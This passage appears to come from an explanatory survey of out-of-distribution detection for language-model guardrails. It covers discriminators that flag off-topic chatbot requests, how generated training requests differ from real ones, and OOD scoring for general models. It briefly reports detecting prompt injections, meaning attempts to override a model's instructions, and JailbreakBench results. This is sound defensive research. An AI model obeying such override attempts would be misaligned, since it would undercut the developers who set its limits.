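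Thresholding the softmax score classifies every maths problem as a familiar comment. Maths problems are not toxic, so the classifier can label them confidently and even correctly although they are nothing like its training data.

Generated outliers work as well as real ones for far OOD but much worse for near OOD. The "real outliers" column is a best case, because those training outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. The generated outliers also had an advantage, because Abbas and colleagues generated outliers and trained a detector separately for each pairing. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can imitate an expected kind of outlier, but it is weaker evidence about unexpected kinds. In the last row, the extra class lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 69%.

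In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained discriminators to recognise requests outside a chatbot's purpose. Each training example pairs a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the chatbot) with a user's request. They used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs, half on-topic and half off-topic. Because the discriminator takes both the system prompt and the request as input, one discriminator can serve many chatbots.

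On 17,201 held-out pairs from GPT-4o, both versions of the discriminator had an AUROC of 99%, compared with 89% for a score based on the similarity of the two texts. Results were nearly as good on pairs written by other language models. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests from outside the project, the AUROC fell to 80% for one version and 92% for the other. Part of the drop may be because Chua and colleagues paired these requests with random system prompts, so many of the harmless ones were probably off-topic too, and a good detector should have flagged them.

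Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where two of the three researchers worked, has used the detector internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues advise labelling a sample of real requests after launch and retraining the detector on it, because generated requests may differ from real ones.

### Results on real requests

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested how large that difference can be. Their chatbot at JPMorgan Chase answers questions about a cash management product. Their training set combined 250 real on-topic requests with 250 generated off-topic ones. As with generated images, a discriminator could learn only to tell generated examples from real ones. Such a discriminator would accept every request in use, because they all come from people.

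Lakara and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by making the generated requests more realistic. One language model wrote the requests, a second tried to tell them from real ones and explained its reasoning, and a third used the explanations to improve the first model's instructions. They repeated this until further changes helped little or they reached a fixed limit. They then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, as the discriminator.

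The test set contained only real requests, 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. The discriminator was 76% accurate, slightly below the 77% that accepting every request would achieve. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.66. These figures imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic requests and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones.

The same model trained on requests from a single round of generation had a macro F1 of 0.45, which implies that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic requests. This is what the shortcut would produce, and it suggests that the extra rounds were worthwhile. But GPT-5.2, working only from written instructions, also scored 0.45, so the bank's idea of what counts as off-topic may be hard to put into words. All these figures are rough because there were so few off-topic requests, but they are far from the 99% that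 Chua and colleagues measured on generated requests.

Some unwanted requests are easier to recognise than off-topic ones. The same method reached a macro F1 of 0.92 when detecting prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) in real requests to another of the bank's systems. Prompt injections often have distinctive features, whereas an off-topic request can be an ordinary question about the wrong product.

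### In-distribution for a general language model

The BBC summariser has a clear training distribution, at least for its final stage, but a general language model trained on much of the internet does not. Hofmann and colleagues list several reasons OOD detection is difficult for such models. Companies often keep the training data secret, the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training has several stages with different data. A conversation might resemble the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions but not the web pages it learned from earlier, or the reverse.

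They made a first attempt with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text. The test outliers were posts from 4chan and Twitter, company annual reports, articles about long COVID, and clinical records. AP-OOD, trained without outliers, had an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 78% for perplexity and 68% for Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity did better here than in summarisation, perhaps because it measured how predictable the input itself was. It still failed on annual reports, with an AUROC of 48%. Much of an annual report is standard wording, which a model can predict easily even if it has seen few such reports.

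It is also debatable whether these texts are OOD. They come from datasets other than the Pile, but the Pile is broad and may contain similar documents. As in the dataset-identification experiments with images, a high AUROC may show only that a detector can tell two collections apart.

For a chatbot with a specific job, it is more useful to define out-of-distribution inputs by that job than by the model's training data. Chua and colleagues give the example of a user asking a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code. The underlying language model has seen a lot of Python and can answer with low perplexity, so a score that measures its familiarity with the text would not flag the request. The request is out of scope only because the developer limited the chatbot to healthcare policy, and a discriminator that reads the developer's instructions can take that limit into account.

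This definition stops working when a system has no set range of topics. Chua and colleagues note that "off-topic" means little for a system told to chat about anything. Its developer can still ask whether an answer is likely to be good, as Ren and colleagues did for summaries, but this tests the quality of the output, which can be poor for reasons other than an unfamiliar input.
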